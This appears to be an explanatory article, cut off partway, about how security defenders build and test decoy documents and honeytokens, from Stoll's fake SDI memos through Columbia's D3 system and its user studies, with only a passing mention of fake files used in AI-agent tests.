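# Decoy documents and honeytokens: how believable fakes are made and tested, and what this teaches about testing AI agents

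## What decoys and honeytokens are, and when realism matters

In computer security, a decoy is a fake item that a defender plants among real ones, hoping an intruder will touch it. It can be almost anything, such as a memo, a password or a row in a customer database. The broad term for these items is honeytoken, a planted piece of data with no legitimate use, so any use of it points to an intrusion. A decoy document is a fake document that the defender wants an intruder to open, copy or act on. Both are related to the honeypot, a whole computer that exists only for intruders to attack. Practitioners use these terms inconsistently, which was one of five findings from a pilot that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran with 121 organizations and 14 suppliers of deception tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

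How realistic a fake needs to be depends a good deal on its purpose. Defenders have faced this question since the 1980s, and people who build tests for AI agents now face it too when they write fake company files.

A famous early case began in August 1986, when an intruder broke into the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. The laboratory let him continue while staff printed out his sessions and tried to trace him. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) is a first-hand account by Clifford Stoll, the astronomer who did much of the tracking. The trace reached a particular German city, but the intruder never stayed connected long enough for technicians to find the individual telephone. To keep him connected longer, the laboratory invented several files that looked like memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program, and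 put them on an obscure machine. The files were written in government jargon and came with a mailing list and form letters offering further documents by mail from a secretary who did not exist. Only the files' owner and a system manager could open them (the intruder had given himself a manager's powers), and an alarm reported anyone who did.

He found the files and spent more than an hour on them, and the technicians finished the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States sent the nonexistent secretary a letter asking to join the mailing list and requesting certain classified information.

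The alarm would have gone off even if the memos had been gibberish. But they had to be believable to keep the intruder reading for an hour, and to convince whoever was behind the letter that more documents were available. It also helped that the memos matched the intruder's interests, since he habitually searched other people's machines for words like "nuclear" and "sdi". Later papers sometimes describe the files differently. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, by Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, calls them non-sensitive government information disguised as classified documents. Stoll, who was there, says all of it was invented, so his account is more reliable.

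The word "honeytokens" came much later. Augusto Paes de Barros proposed it on a security mailing list in February 2003, and Lance Spitzner of the Honeynet Project forwarded the message to a second list the same day. Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, described honeytokens as documents, spreadsheets or web pages "that no one should be touching". His longer article that July, Symantec's *Honeytokens* (2003), counts Stoll's files as an early example, along with the fake towns that mapmakers are said to have drawn to catch copyists.

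Spitzner's best example is a fake hospital record for a patient named John F. Kennedy. Hundreds of employees may have legitimate access to a patient database, so it is hopeless to work out who should be looking at which records. But nobody is treating this patient, so an employee who opens the record is most likely looking through records without a work reason. The record is a poor forgery, but that hardly matters because the employee has already opened it by the time he can judge it. Spitzner cautions that the employee may simply be confused, and that other evidence is needed to establish intent.

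*Honeyfiles* (Yuill, Zappe and colleagues, 2004) turned the idea into a working system for ordinary users. A honeyfile is a honeytoken file that raises an alert when opened. Users of a shared file server could mark any of their own files as honeyfiles. The deception deliberately relied only on a file's name and location, not its contents. A file called "passwords.txt" tempts someone who is browsing, while one called "sysrun1.dll" blends in and catches someone who copies a whole directory. To keep owners from opening their own honeyfiles by mistake, the paper suggests names that look odd only to them, such as "complete-passwords.txt" for a person who keeps no partial lists.

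Yuill and his co-authors then had three students with security skills test the prototype, and at least one honeyfile detected each of them. Three students are too few to estimate a detection rate, but their behavior may be more informative. They found the files dull and did not look very hard, so the researchers suggested placing bait near the top of the directory tree. The researchers also learned that building the surrounding fake system took a long time. File contents and timestamps were especially hard to fake because every false detail had to agree with the others.

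### How a decoy raises an alarm

The honeyfile system relies on an access monitor, a program that watches the file server and emails the owner when somebody opens a marked file. The email gives the file's name and the network address of the computer that opened it. Because the monitor runs on the server, an intruder who takes over a user's workstation does not thereby gain control of it. Legitimate software, such as search tools and nightly backup programs, also opens files, so the defender has to write exceptions. Virvilis and Serrano point out in *Changing the game* that the same approach works for fake database rows, although logging every query slows the database.

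A beacon puts the alarm in the document itself. In the Word files that Bowen and his group made at Columbia University, the beacon was a hidden link to an image on a remote server. Opening the document made Word fetch the image, and the request carried a code identifying that particular decoy. Their PDF files used a small script instead. A beacon can work even after a thief has copied the file to another computer, provided the software there fetches the image or runs the script. In the Columbia tests, the PDF beacon sent its signal all eleven times the file was opened in Adobe's reader, but in neither of the two trials with other readers. The Word beacon failed in Google Docs and in OpenOffice, each tried once. Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024), in *WiP*, note that a thief who reads the file offline may not trigger the beacon. A beacon can also reveal that the document is a decoy,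 because an ordinary tax form does not contact a server when someone opens it. Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring Technologies for Mitigating Insider Threats*, therefore concede that such beacons may catch only the least sophisticated attackers.

The remaining method is to plant a credential that looks like it works and watch for anyone who tries it. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes a case from April 2025, when an intruder exploited a flaw in one of the software company's automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The intruder copied stored secrets, including a key to Amazon's cloud service that Grafana had planted, and ran them through TruffleHog, a tool that looks for leaked credentials and checks whether they work. TruffleHog tested the planted key by calling Amazon, which set off the alert. Grafana says it contained the intrusion within minutes.

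A watched credential works without a monitor on the victim's machine and doesn't depend on the thief's software, but it triggers no alert if the thief reads it and never tries it. People who aren't thieves can also set it off. Before Grafana announced the scheme internally, a few of its own staff triggered tokens while looking around.

### Detecting, misleading and wearing down

Defenders plant fakes to detect intruders, to mislead them, or to make them spend time and effort sorting the real from the fake. The forger's task differs greatly depending on the aim.

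A decoy can need very little realism to detect an intruder. Yuill and colleagues suggest filling a web server's script directory with empty files named after programs known to be vulnerable. Opening one is enough to raise the alarm. The Columbia group, which put far more work into content, acknowledges that an interesting name may matter more for detection than convincing text, because an attacker may have to open a decoy to judge it. A monitored credential needs to be a little more believable, because an attacker has to think it worth trying.

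To mislead an intruder, a decoy must remain believable after he reads it. *Deception for Computer Security Defense* (Yuill, Feer and colleagues, 2004) identifies the target of deception as the attacker's decision-making, which an empty file will not influence for long. The security firm Resecurity recently tried a more realistic decoy. Its own report, *Synthetic Data*, describes imitating company environments so that defenders can watch attackers at work. In November 2025 the firm noticed a cybercrime group, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, probing its public services. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Trap Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters in Honeypot*, it built an imitation business application with more than 28,000 consumer records, over 190,000 payment records and some generated chat messages, using data exposed in earlier breaches. It also planted a fake account on an underground marketplace.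 Between December 12 and 24 the attackers sent over 188,000 requests to try to copy the data. In early January they boasted on Telegram that they had breached the firm.

The requests are weak evidence that anyone believed the fakes, since an automated tool will copy anything. The boast is better evidence, though it is odd because Resecurity had publicly described the trap about a week earlier. The group said it had known about the ruse and had "fully owned" the company anyway. Resecurity replied that the screenshots showed only the imitation system and a chat account made for a fictitious employee, and the group later took the post down. Nearly all of this rests on Resecurity's account, and the group may have been bluffing. If that account is right, the fakes were convincing enough for the group to present them as stolen data.

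Making thieves do more work to sort real data from fake is also an old trick. Bill Cheswick's *An Evening with Berferd* mentions a bogus password file left where intruders tend to look. Passwords in such a file are scrambled, so a thief needs computing time to recover them. The file only had to look real until someone recovered the passwords, which read "why are you wasting your time".

Bowen and colleagues wanted to do this on a much larger scale, with perhaps a hundred decoys for each real document. A thief who copied fifty real documents would also take five thousand fakes, and spending a minute on each file would take 84 hours. Their long-term hope was to flood the black market with so many fakes that stolen data would lose its value. The plan depends on thieves having to check each file individually, which they wouldn't need to do if one keyword search could remove the fakes.

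Honeyfiles can also deter attackers with very little forging. Yuill and colleagues compare them to landmines, because just knowing that some are present may make attackers slow down or stay away.

### What the intruder already knows

A fake that fools a stranger may not fool a colleague. Researchers therefore separate intruders by what they know when they arrive.

A masquerader uses someone else's account or computer, for example with a stolen password or at an unlocked laptop. Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues presume that he knows less about the system than its owner does. He therefore has to search, and a decoy can be placed where he would look but the owner would not. However, he can compare the decoys with the owner's real files.

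The insider with legitimate access, whom the Columbia papers call a traitor, uses his own credentials. He knows who works in the finance department and what an internal report looks like, and he may have heard that decoys are in use. Virvilis and Serrano add that a malicious administrator may know exactly which security measures are running and may be able to control them. The invented secretary at Berkeley would probably have failed at once against an insider, who could have checked whether she worked there.

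An outside attacker begins with public information, such as job titles, the software on a web server, and the names of staff on social networks. Once inside, he has to explore, and honeyfiles work well then because he usually has nothing to check a file name against in a directory he has never visited. But he learns more about the system over time. Stoll's intruder was an outsider who read the laboratory's email for signs that anyone had noticed him, and at one site he came back after six months to use an account he had created.

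An attacker's ability to check a decoy matters as much as where he comes from, and Bowen and colleagues rank attackers by this ability. The weakest can only glance at a decoy. A stronger one looks up the name in it to see whether the person exists, and a still stronger one has powerful tools or well-informed contacts. The most dangerous is a highly privileged user who may know that the system contains decoys. To deal with this user, they borrow a principle from encryption, where knowing the method does not help without the key. Similarly, knowing that there are decoys should not be enough to pick them out. They call designing a scheme that achieves this an open problem.

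### The chance rate and the distinguisher

We can measure how convincing decoys are by comparing how often an intruder picks the real file with how often a blind guess would. If one of thirteen budget files is real and the other twelve are fake, a blind guess finds the real one with probability 1/13, or about 8 percent. This is the chance rate. If each fake carries an alarm and the intruder opens files in random order until he reaches the real one, he will open six fakes on average and has only a 1 in 13 chance of avoiding them all.

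Suppose he notices that eight of the files were created in the same minute and guesses correctly that someone made them in a batch. He sets them aside, which leaves five candidates. His chance of picking the real file first rises to 1/5, and he can expect to open two fakes before finding it instead of six. If all twelve fakes had been created in that minute, he would have gone straight to the real file. The date check is a distinguisher, a test that tells real from fake better than guessing does.

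Bowen and colleagues use the smallest version of this test, in which an attacker sees one real document and one decoy and tries to choose the real one. They define a decoy as perfectly believable if the attacker does no better than the chance rate of 1/2. Believability is one of several design properties they list, and flatness, the standard measure for decoy passwords, rests on a similar comparison. A success rate is hard to interpret without the chance rate. An attacker who picks the one real file out of thirteen 20 percent of the time is succeeding at 2.6 times the chance rate, while a 50 percent success rate with two documents is the same as guessing.

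The tests that expose decoys in practice are often this crude. TruffleHog, the tool whose use exposed Grafana's intruder, recognizes the free version of such planted keys without contacting Amazon, so it doesn't set off the alarm. Grafana was paying for a version that TruffleHog did not recognize. Landsborough and colleagues report that researchers found the same string of characters in one honeytoken supplier's Amazon keys, and that the supplier's decoy documents shared a template, a file size and old creation dates, all of which can be checked without reading the text.

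One working method for telling a decoy from a real document shows that the decoy is imperfect. Failing to find such a method is much weaker evidence that the decoy is perfect, because the result covers only the people who tried and the information they had. The Columbia experiment gives the attacker only the two documents, while a real intruder may have much more information. In an example from Yuill and colleagues, an intruder installs a keystroke logger, learns which files the owner uses, and opens only those, so he would avoid even a decoy with flawless text.

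## The Columbia decoy documents and their design properties

Stoll's laboratory wrote its fake memos by hand, and people who used honeyfiles had to supply their own. In 2009 Bowen and colleagues at Columbia wanted a program to generate decoy documents in bulk, so they had to define what makes a good one. They listed seven properties and gave each a formula. Several of the formulas are weaker than the ideas behind them, but later Columbia papers kept the list with small changes.

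M is the set of all documents on a system and D is the set of decoys among them, so M − D is the set of real documents. A is the attacker, U is the legitimate user, and Pr means probability. ε is a threshold that the defender chooses.

### Believability and the paired experiment

The formula for believability builds on the test introduced earlier, in which an attacker tries to tell one decoy from one real document. The tester draws the real document at random from M − D, and the result is 1 if the attacker picks it and 0 if he picks the decoy. The decoy is perfect when

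Pr(Exp(A, D, M) = 1) = 1/2

The model for this is "perfect secrecy" in cryptography, where an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no information about the original.

But the formula covers only one attacker. Someone who flips a coin will score 1/2 against any decoy, even a blank page, so the condition has to hold for every attacker, as it would in cryptography. A decoy is also imperfect if attackers score far below 1/2. If people mistake it for the real document 80 percent of the time, the two must differ visibly, and an attacker who learned of this result could reverse his choices and be right 80 percent of the time.

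A Columbia patent, *Methods, systems, and media for baiting inside attackers*, describes a more practical version of the test. Volunteers compare a decoy with a real document, and the decoy can pass if they pick it as the authentic one at least 50 percent of the time. A decoy picked 80 percent of the time would pass, which is reasonable if the attacker looks only once. The administrator can also set a different pass mark, and a lower one may be enough for detection.

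Because the real document is chosen at random, a decoy tax form might be compared with a real shopping list. An attacker who knows that the generator makes many tax forms could then identify the decoy without finding any flaw in it. The score therefore depends on both the quality of the decoy and the type of document it imitates. Comparing tax forms only with other tax forms would separate the two effects.

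### What the two documents leave out

In the 2009 experiment, the attacker must choose between the two documents "using only information intrinsic to" them, so he can read them as closely as he likes but can't look anything up. This excludes most of what a real intruder could check: the folder the file was in, the other files there, whether the owner ever opens it, and whether the person named in it exists. Even the file's name and date are arguably excluded, because the operating system stores them outside the document. In *Bait and Snitch*, Voris, Jermyn and colleagues consider realistic names and modification dates critical and content secondary, since opening the file should already have set off the alarm.

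The restriction fits badly with the four levels of attacker introduced earlier:

| Level | What the attacker can use | What might fool him |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Whatever he notices at first glance | A document with a beacon |
| Medium | Outside checks, such as looking a name up in a phone directory | A decoy whose details other sources confirm |
| High | The most powerful tools, and contacts who know the organization | Perhaps only a perfect decoy |
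| Highly privileged | Special access, sophisticated tools and possibly the knowledge that decoys are present | An open problem |

The experiment covers only low-level attackers and those who can examine the file itself more expertly. Its rules don't allow even a medium-level attacker to check the phone directory. Bowen and colleagues suggest that a perfect decoy might also fool a high-level attacker, who can ask people who know the organization, but this doesn't follow from their definition. Even if a letter from someone like Berkeley's invented secretary were flawless, a contact in the office would still recognize it as fake.

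Bowen (2011) seems to have seen the problem. *Design and Analysis of Decoy Systems for Computer Security* dropped the restriction and let the attacker do anything within a limit c on time, computing power or some other effort. This is a better definition, because a decoy may fool someone with a minute to spare but not someone with a day. However, Bowen never gives c a value or even a unit. Many of the checks that matter also take very little effort. Looking up a name, for example, takes seconds. To be useful, a claim of believability would have to state the limit, for example "nobody beats chance after two minutes of reading with no internet access". *Bait and Snitch* returned to something like the old wording, describing a decoy that nobody can recognize "in the absence of any additional information".

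### Enticing and conspicuous decoys

An enticing document is one that the attacker wants. Let P be the set of documents he prefers, let |M| be the number of documents on the system, and let m → M mean that he chooses document m out of M. A document is enticing when

Pr(m → M | m ∈ P) > ε, where ε > 1/|M|

and a decoy d is enticing when

Pr(d → M | d ∈ D) = Pr(m → M | m ∈ P)

The attacker must be more likely to choose an enticing document than if he picked at random, and as likely to choose the decoy as a real document he wants.

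The formula measures how far a file stands out from its neighbors, which isn't the same as how much the thief wants it. Suppose a directory holds 200 files, so a random pick lands on any given file 0.5 percent of the time. If a thief who is after money chooses each of the ten bank files 5 percent of the time, those files are enticing, and a decoy needs 5 percent as well. Now suppose a folder holds only 20 bank files, all equally tempting. He still chooses each one 5 percent of the time, but that is exactly 1/|M|, the same as a random pick, so none of them counts as enticing.

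The equals sign is also a problem. A decoy that the thief chooses six times as often as any real bank file fails the definition, although it would make an excellent alarm. Equality is hard to justify for detection, and Voris and colleagues changed the condition to "at least equal". Equality makes some sense if the decoy has to blend in, since a file that is too tempting may look like a trap. Both versions depend on P, which the defender doesn't know. To learn what attackers prefer, he would have to watch what they choose, which is what he wanted to predict.

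The 2009 paper proposes a more modest practical test. The defender picks broad categories of interest, such as finance or medical records, collects common search terms for each, and writes decoys that contain those terms. The defender then runs the searches and counts how often decoys appear among the top ten results. This is easy, but it mostly measures whether an intruder would find the decoy. Bowen and colleagues say that it would also work as a measure of conspicuousness.

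A conspicuous decoy is easy to come across, and the unit here is the user action, such as listing a directory or running a search. V₀ is the set of documents in view at login, V₁ is the set that takes one action to see, and so on. A decoy that first comes into view after n actions is conspicuous when

Pr(V₀) × Pr(V₁) × … × Pr(Vₙ) > ε, where ε > 0

For a file on the desktop, Pr(V₀) is 1. Suppose instead that the decoy is in a folder inside another folder. If half of all intruders open the outer folder and 40 percent of those open the inner one, the product is 1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. This multiplication is valid only if each probability is measured among intruders who reached the previous step, which the notation doesn't show. The threshold also rules out almost nothing, since it only has to be above zero. A file that one intruder in a million would reach could count as conspicuous.

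A more useful, plain-language measure is the average number of actions an intruder takes before the decoy appears, ideally none or one. That number depends on the intruder. Someone who searches for "tax" may see the decoy at once, while someone who searches for "payroll" may never see it.

A count of opened files alone makes it easy to confuse enticingness with conspicuousness. If everyone opens a file on the desktop, they may have wanted it, or it may have been the first thing they saw. The 2009 paper calls enticingness probably the most important property in one passage and detectability in another. In later user studies, the group returned to the question of which property matters most.

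### Detectable and variable decoys

A decoy is detectable if an alert follows when the attacker takes it:

Pr(d → M : Alert(A, d) = 1) ≥ ε

Ideally ε is 1. No single alarm is that reliable, so the Columbia group put several in the same document. If two alarms each miss 20 percent of thefts and fail independently, together they miss 4 percent. They may not fail independently, though, since no alarm that needs the network can go off if the thief reads the file on a disconnected computer. More seriously, the formula doesn't account for false alarms, so an alarm that rang constantly would have an ε of 1.

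Variability concerns the whole set of decoys. If the same sentence appears in a hundred of them, one search finds them all. The formula reuses the paired experiment with a fresh decoy, d′:

Pr(d′ → D : Exp(A, D, M, d′) = 1) = 1/2

The attacker does no better than chance at recognizing the next decoy, even after seeing any number of earlier ones that he knows are fake. If he can recognize the next one after studying N known decoys, the paper calls the set an "N-strong variant".

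Bowen and colleagues add that, statistically, the decoys are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is a separate draw from the same source. This isn't enough, because a generator that puts one fixed sentence into every decoy can still meet this condition, and the thief can search for the sentence. The defender needs decoys that differ from each other as real documents do. *Bait and Snitch* comes closer to this by asking for as much variety among the decoys as among the documents around them.

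### Obvious to the owner, invisible to the thief

The last two properties protect the people who work on the system. Decoys are non-interfering if, for every real document m, the user is as likely to reach it with the decoys present as without them:

Pr(Access(U, m) = 1) = Pr(Access(U, m) = 1 | D)

This leaves out the time users lose, since a user who opens five decoys before finding the right report has still reached it. Voris, Boggs and Stolfo, in *Lost in Translation*, point out that more believable decoys waste more of ordinary users' time. The Columbia patent suggests counting these mistakes. When someone opens a decoy, the owner receives an email and can report that he opened it himself. After more than three such reports, the system might rename or remove the decoy.

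A decoy is differentiable if the owner always recognizes it. The formula is the believability experiment with the user in the attacker's place:

Pr(Exp(U, D, M) = 1) = 1

Given the same two documents, then, the thief must be right half of the time and the owner every time. If the owner could do this from the pages alone, a thief could apply the same test, so the owner must know something that isn't on the page, such as which files he wrote or a secret sign. The original experiment excludes outside information, so the inverted version makes sense only if the owner is exempt from that rule.

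This works reasonably well against a masquerader, who has the owner's password but doesn't remember the owner's files. It fails against an insider who steals from his own account, because A and U are then the same person, who would have to be right every time and also only half of the time. Decoys might still catch him on a large shared drive where nobody remembers every file, but honest colleagues would open them by mistake there too.

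The Columbia researchers tried several ways to help the owner, but not a thief, tell decoys from real documents. One, described in the patent, uses a sheet of transparent plastic with a pattern printed on it. Every document, real or fake, displays a random-looking pattern on the screen when opened, and laying the sheet over it reveals a word or picture that shows the owner which kind it is. A thief would have to steal the sheet as well as the files. But the owner has to open the document to check it, which may set off the alarm.

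*Lost in Translation* proposes a simpler solution, writing the decoys in a language nobody uses at work and leaving a few tempting company names or technical terms in English. The owner sees at once that the file isn't his. The thief has to copy the text into a translation service, which is a clearer sign of bad intent than opening a file. To test this, Voris and colleagues ran excerpts from five web articles through a chain of up to five machine translations. A Hebrew professor rated the intelligibility of the Hebrew versions at an average of 5 out of 10 after one or two translations and 4 after three. The researchers also translated excerpts back into English and searched the web for the first sentence of each. After five translations, the search still found one of the five source articles in its top ten results.

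No thieves or owners took part, so the test only shows how much the text degrades and how easily someone can trace it. A thief in an English-speaking office could also notice the foreign language and ignore every file in Albanian, which would make the owner's sign a distinguisher for the thief too. The researchers suggest choosing a language that fits the employee's background. This makes the decoy harder to dismiss, but perhaps also harder for the owner to recognize if he reads that language.

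### How D3 makes a decoy

The Columbia group implemented its ideas in a website called the Decoy Document Distributor (D3). A registered user asks for a type of document, and D3 fills a template with personal and financial details from a database of fake identities. The patent shows an eBay receipt, credit card letters, a shopping list, a vacation note, a medical bill and a tax form. The user then downloads the decoy and puts it among the real files.

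Forms are a sensible choice for decoys because most of the text on a tax form, for example, is the same for everyone, and only the entries need to be invented. But using templates reduces variability. Anyone with a D3 account could download a batch of decoys and look for shared wording or layout.

Many of the documents contained logins that looked usable. Some were for accounts at a bank that cooperated on condition of anonymity, and others were for Columbia student accounts and Gmail. A script regularly logged in to each Gmail bait account and read the network addresses of the last five visits. It raised an alert if it found an address other than its own, or if it couldn't log in, since a thief might have changed the password.

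Failed logins have innocent causes too. Bowen monitored five Gmail accounts for five months and calculated each error rate from 36,000 login attempts. Each account had between 132 and 140 login errors, or nearly one a day. Usually all the accounts failed at once, probably because of a network problem. When just one failed, the only way to tell whether the cause was innocent was to wait and see whether access came back, which typically took minutes.

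The PayPal monitor, which Bowen describes in the same thesis, had a different weakness. PayPal displayed only the time of the last login, to the nearest minute, so the monitor compared this with the time of its own last visit and ignored differences of up to 75 seconds. A thief who logged in within that window would go undetected. The chance of missing him is the length of the window divided by the time between checks. Bowen settled on hourly checks, which make the chance 75/3,600, or about 2 percent. Checking every half hour doubles it to 4 percent, and checking once a day cuts it to under 0.1 percent, but then the alert may arrive a day late.

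D3 also adds the beacons described earlier. To test them, the researchers had people they had contacted online open documents on their own computers. The Word beacon worked in four of five trials in Word on Windows XP and in both trials on a Mac. These people had agreed to open the files, so the results don't show whether the beacon would work against a thief trying to avoid it.

As a backup, D3 hides a distinctive sequence of words in a part of the document file that most reading programs ignore. Security software can look for this marker when a program loads the file or when the file leaves the network. A thief who learns what the markers look like could also search for them.

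Bowen added two properties to the list, expiration and cost. A decoy expires at a time E, after which either attackers can recognize it or its alarm no longer works. A bait account may expire on first use, because the thief sees that it has no money in it. Voris and colleagues note more simply that thieves often want recent data, so a fake invoice loses its appeal as it ages. Cost is the money and work needed to make decoys and keep them running.

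### A secret key and the "perfect decoy"

*Designing Host and Network Sensors to Mitigate the Insider Threat*, by Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues, describes a program that puts a code into every PDF on a computer, so that a thief can't find the decoys by searching for marked files. The code is in a place that doesn't affect how the page looks. It is random in a real document, but in a decoy the program calculates it from words in the document and a secret key. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, nobody without the key can tell a calculated code from a random one. A monitor that has the key repeats the calculation whenever a program opens a file, and raises an alarm if the codes match.

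This applies the encryption principle from the attacker levels. The researchers call these documents perfect decoys and claim that only someone with the key could recognize them.

The claim is too strong, because the mathematics covers only the code. Any employee would spot a decoy that misspelled the company's name, even if its code were perfect. According to the same article, the believability of D3's beacon documents depends on realistic content, unlike that of the documents with codes. But any document a thief will read needs realistic content. It would be more accurate to call the code a perfect marker. It works only if the real documents also have codes, and a privileged insider may be able to get the key.

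The researchers tested the monitor on a Windows computer with 108 decoys and 2,000 ordinary PDFs. It caught every attempt to load a decoy, but it also raised false alarms when the antivirus program scanned the files. The monitor scored perfectly on the formula for detectability despite these false alarms, but its owner would soon have learned to ignore it unless someone fixed them.

### The honeypot trial

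Real insider attacks are too rare for a university to wait for one, so Bowen and colleagues sought out intruders. They set up several virtual computers with home directories for three invented users. To make the home directories look used, they copied in real data from personal accounts elsewhere and changed the names. The home directories then held at least 15 directories and between 50 and 100 files. Finally, they added D3 decoys with names such as "stolen passwords", "credit card", "private data" and "Gmail AccountInfo".

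The researchers first created accounts with passwords that automated attacks often guess. The intruders who got in seemed interested only in adding the machines to networks of hijacked computers, which the researchers decided was too risky to allow on a university network. They instead posted messages on web forums and chat channels that appeared to come from a novice and included the machines' names and working usernames and passwords.

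Twenty visitors came in the first week, most of them within eight hours of a posting. The researchers told them apart by network address and behavior. Some stayed for minutes and others for hours. They typically checked who else was logged in, looked at or deleted the record of past commands, and explored the files. Decoys were almost always among the first few files they opened.

Visitors tried three times to use Gmail credentials from a decoy. Another visitor changed the password on a bait Gmail account, and someone tried once to use the university login from the file of "stolen" passwords. In all, 5 of the 20 visitors set off an alarm. Visitors also tried at least twice to copy decoys to another machine, and several deleted everything, including the decoys. No beacon set off an alarm, because the machines had no software that could open the documents containing the beacons.

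The trial shows that a monitored credential can catch a stranger in someone else's account, but how often it would do so is much harder to estimate. Anyone could have followed the invitation, and the researchers acknowledge that an unknown share of the visitors were just curious and would never have tried a stolen password. If only ten of the twenty visitors were thieves, five alarms would mean a detection rate of 50 percent, not 25. Even if all twenty were thieves drawn at random from a larger population, five alarms would be compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 49 percent.

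Bowen and colleagues argue that visitors who took the time to use the credentials must have found them believable. This is weak evidence, because trying a password takes only a few seconds. A thief who is 90 percent sure that a login is fake may still try it, since he has little to lose if he doesn't expect an alarm. The visitors also opened files with names like "stolen passwords", which ought to have made a careful intruder suspicious, because hardly anyone would give that name to a file of their own passwords. This suggests that the visitors were incautious or didn't care whether the files were genuine.

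They were also easy opponents, near the bottom of the four levels, because they had picked up a login from a public forum and knew nothing about its supposed owner. Bowen and colleagues say they had no good way to test the system on insiders who use their own credentials.

There was also no comparison group, such as a second set of machines with the same monitored logins in files with ordinary names or in documents with obviously fake contents. If visitors had tried those logins just as often, the decoys' realism would have made no difference to them. Unlike participants in the paired experiment, the visitors were not asked to choose between a real document and a decoy, though Bowen later put a similar question to human judges using fake network traffic.

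## How many decoys to plant, and where: the Columbia user studies

Nobody did real work on the machines in the honeypot trial, so it couldn't show how often owners would set off their own alarms. It also gave little guidance on how many decoys a computer needs or where to put them. Malek Ben Salem, a doctoral student in the Columbia group, investigated these questions in two studies with computer science students. Ben Salem and Salvatore Stolfo published the results in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011), and *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) gives a longer account.

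Both studies used documents from D3 and the monitor that recognizes decoys by a secret code. The monitor counts a "touch" whenever any program reads, copies or zips a decoy.

### How often owners touch their own decoys

In the first study, 52 students planted decoys on their own computers. They were split into four groups of 13, and each student planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys, depending on the group. The students chose the folders and file names, and were advised to pick ones that would tempt a thief but not confuse the computer's owner. One student named a file "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf" because he didn't know anyone called Sylvia. The monitor ran for about a week. Ben Salem ignored the first hour, when students might still be moving and renaming files.

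The four groups touched their decoys 2, 6, 9 and 24 times. Ben Salem concludes that interference grows faster than linearly, so that doubling the number of decoys more than doubles the false alarms.

The trend is less clear in the rate per decoy. The thirteen students with ten decoys each had 130 in total, so two touches is a rate of 1.5 per hundred decoys. The rates for the other groups are 2.3, 2.3 and 4.6. Between 20 and 30 decoys, touches rose in exact proportion to the number of decoys, and one more touch in the smallest group would have given it the same rate as the next two.

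The claim therefore depends on the students with 40 decoys, and one of them made nine of that group's 24 touches. Without that student, the group's rate is 3.1 touches per hundred decoys. The totals for the four groups would then be 2, 6, 9 and 15 touches, while a constant rate of 2.5 per hundred would predict about 3, 7, 10 and 12. The differences could easily be chance. Still, more than half of the students with 40 decoys touched at least one, so the problem wasn't confined to one person. It is also plausible that touches grow faster than the number of decoys, since someone who has used up the quiet folders has to put the remaining decoys in busier ones. Ben Salem calls the result preliminary and says it needs a longer study.

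The number of accidental touches depended heavily on the folder. Downloads had the most, nine, although one student made eight of them. My Music came second, probably because media players scan it for new songs. Differentiability can't prevent this kind of false alarm, because a media player scans the decoys even if the owner can tell they are fake.

Overall, the students averaged slightly less than one false alarm each per week, which Ben Salem finds very encouraging. At the students' rates, though, an organization with 1,000 employees would get about 150 false alarms a week with ten decoys per person, 460 with twenty and 1,850 with forty. The students had also planted the decoys themselves only days before. Employees might trigger more false alarms after six months, or if an administrator had planted the decoys for them.

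### Forty students search a colleague's computer

For the second study, Ben Salem needed people to act as thieves. None of the students who had shared data about their normal computer use would lend their machines for a simulated attack, so the study used a laboratory computer. It held more than 100,000 files copied from a machine in a university research environment, including at least 80 with personal information that a thief could use.

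Forty students played masqueraders. In the scenario they were given, they were close to bankruptcy, had wrecked a car they hadn't paid for, and shared an office with John Smith, who had won an undeserved promotion and kept all his passwords on his laptop. John had gone out for fast food and left the laptop on. Each student had 15 minutes to find anything that could be turned into money. The students knew the researchers were monitoring them but didn't know there were decoys.

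The number of decoys ranged from 10 to 40, with ten students tested at each number. Ben Salem put the decoys in the folders that students in the first study had used most often.

All forty participants touched at least one decoy, 17 of them in the first minute and another ten in the second. (The thesis's concluding chapter gives 35 percent for the first minute, which would be 14 people.) The two slowest took about ten minutes. One was mainly interested in online banking and first touched a decoy in the browser's Favorites folder. The other expected the valuable files to be under the administrator's account and touched only one decoy. They faced 40 and 30 decoys respectively, so more decoys didn't help much against someone who looked elsewhere.

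Ben Salem uses the result to estimate how reliable decoys are. Suppose each masquerader had a 10 percent chance of going ten minutes without touching one. The decoys would catch each person with probability 0.9, and all forty with probability

0.9⁴⁰ = 0.0148

This is the p-value in the thesis. If masqueraders were more likely to escape, catching all forty would be even less likely. Ben Salem concludes that, with 98 percent probability, decoys catch a masquerader within ten minutes at least 90 percent of the time.

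That is a common misreading of a p-value. The 0.0148 is the probability of catching all forty if the detection rate were 90 percent. It isn't the probability that the rate is below 90 percent, which also depends on how likely such a rate seemed before the experiment. The ten-minute window also matches the slowest participants' times, so Ben Salem may have chosen it after seeing them.

The calculation also pools the four groups. Only ten people faced twenty decoys, and the chance of catching all ten would be about 35 percent if the true detection rate were 90 percent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and about 5 percent if it were 74 percent. The formula also treats the forty participants as independent draws from all masqueraders, but they were all students in one department who had read the same story and searched the same computer. Their results may not apply to a thief who is looking for source code and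 never goes near the tax folder.

The students took their roles seriously. In a questionnaire afterwards, 80 percent said the story had affected how they approached the task. One tried to hide the screen with his body, and many cleared the record of what they had done. Ben Salem and Stolfo, in *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies*, defend the role-playing by citing Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people followed an authority's instructions against their own values. But obedience may also make students behave differently from real thieves. A student told to find valuable files in 15 minutes has every reason to open whatever looks promising, while a real thief has more to lose and can stop if something seems wrong.

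### Thieves, borrowers and the undecided

To find out whether touching decoys reveals bad intent, Ben Salem compared three groups of ten people using the same computer, which held 30 decoys. The first group got the bankruptcy story. The benign group was told that their own machine had broken down just before a client meeting and that the unfinished report was a joint project with John. The neutral group had no particular reason to use John's laptop and could leave it alone.

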